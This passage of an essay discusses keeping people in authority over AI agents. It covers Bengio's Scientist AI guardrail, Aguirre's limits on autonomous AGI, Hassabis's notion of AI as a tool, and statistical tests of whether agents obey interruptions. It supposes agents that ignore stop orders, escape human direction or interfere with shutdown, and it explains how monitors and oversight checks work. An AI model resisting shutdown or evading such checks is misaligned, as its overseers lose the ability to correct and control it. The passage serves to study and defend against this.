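Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, which could help with Argon. Before an Argon agent deleted a file or changed a setting, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a separate program would block the action if that chance was too high. The limit would have to be very strict, because if an agent took 1,000 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result would be about 9.5%. The guardrail would also need to understand Argon's actions at least as well as Argon does.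 Bengio and colleagues proposed it as a line of research, not a finished product. Even so, a monitor with no aims of its own would be better than having one copy of an agent check another.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop companies from building autonomous AGI. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. His policy assumes that people can get most of what they want from systems that lack at least one of these, and that governments can enforce the limit, partly by restricting computing power.

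Aguirre would accept the tokamak controller because, although highly autonomous, it is not general. Argon's agents come closer to the combination he fears. His proposal fits the evidence so far better than the others because it would allow all the systems with the clearest benefits. But it would give up whatever only an autonomous AGI could achieve, and it depends on rival governments keeping to the same limit, which they have shown little sign of doing.

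### Two meanings of "tool"

In all of these arguments, a tool is a system that leaves action to people. Hassabis's position is easier to defend if "tool" means that people hold authority over the system. They choose its purpose, inspect and correct its work, and can stop it, but the system may plan and act on its own within those limits. The tokamak controller is a tool only in this second sense.

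A system can also be a tool in the first sense but not the second. A hospital AI might only make recommendations, which the doctors always follow because they are too busy to check them. The doctors would carry out every action, but they wouldn't really be in charge. Hassabis could fairly say that his critics should ask who has authority rather than whether a machine acts.

He also has a good scientific reason to want machines that plan. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests to compare ten new battery materials. If it divides them evenly in advance, each material gets ten. If it tests each material four times, drops the worst five and divides the remaining 60 tests among the other five, each of those gets 16 in total. The typical error in their results falls by about a fifth, with no extra tests. A person can make one decision like this, but an automated laboratory might need thousands a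 day. People could still set the budget, forbid dangerous materials and stop the work.

Hassabis has used "tool" in yet another way when talking about consciousness. In McDowell's transcript, a student asks Hassabis what he would not want AI to touch. He recommends that "we build our first systems as tools, intelligent tools", which he thinks is challenging enough because "that's already AGI". People could then use these systems to study neuroscience and philosophy, and define consciousness more rigorously. Society would only then decide whether to cross what he calls a second Rubicon, by making entities that at least seem conscious.

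This is a sensible order if he is right that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. But developers would need to know the first AGI wasn't conscious before it had helped them define consciousness. They can avoid making a system *seem* conscious, for instance by not training it to talk about its feelings, but that doesn't show whether it has any. The plan also doesn't establish human authority, because an AGI without consciousness could still ignore an order to stop.

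### How to tell whether people are in charge

It is hard to tell whether people have authority over a system while they and the system agree. The useful evidence comes from orders that interfere with the system's task. Testers could interrupt agents at random, including when the agents are about to finish something, and record whether they stop. An agent that ignored one order in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of obeying 300 in a row, so testers would need about 300 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. The tests would also have to be indistinguishable from real work to the agents, which is already difficult to achieve with current models.

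*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) shows that Google DeepMind takes this risk seriously. The company's framework for managing severe risks now covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. A written framework is a start, but test results would be much better evidence.

The people who approve an agent's plans need testing too. If a safety officer approves 200 plans in a row, the plans may all be good, or she may have stopped reading them. Her employer could find out by mixing in 20 plans with serious faults. Catching 19 would show that she is really checking the plans, while catching only four would mean the agent is effectively making the decisions. Gwern reports signs that the people who oversee American military drones were becoming a rubber stamp in the same way, because of the pressure of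 work.

The outside tests that Hassabis proposed in his July 2026 essay would help reveal a system that was escaping human direction, especially if developers also followed his suggestion that models reason in text people can read. Outsiders would also need to see how developers responded to the results. It would be impressive if a company withdrew a profitable agent because independent testers found that it sometimes ignored their instructions, and more impressive if the testers could force the company to withdraw it.

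Who has authority over a model also matters. When Google supplies a model to the Pentagon without any right to veto how it is used, the model may follow every order and still be outside Google's control. It would still be a tool, but whether it was a tool for humanity would depend on what the Pentagon ordered.
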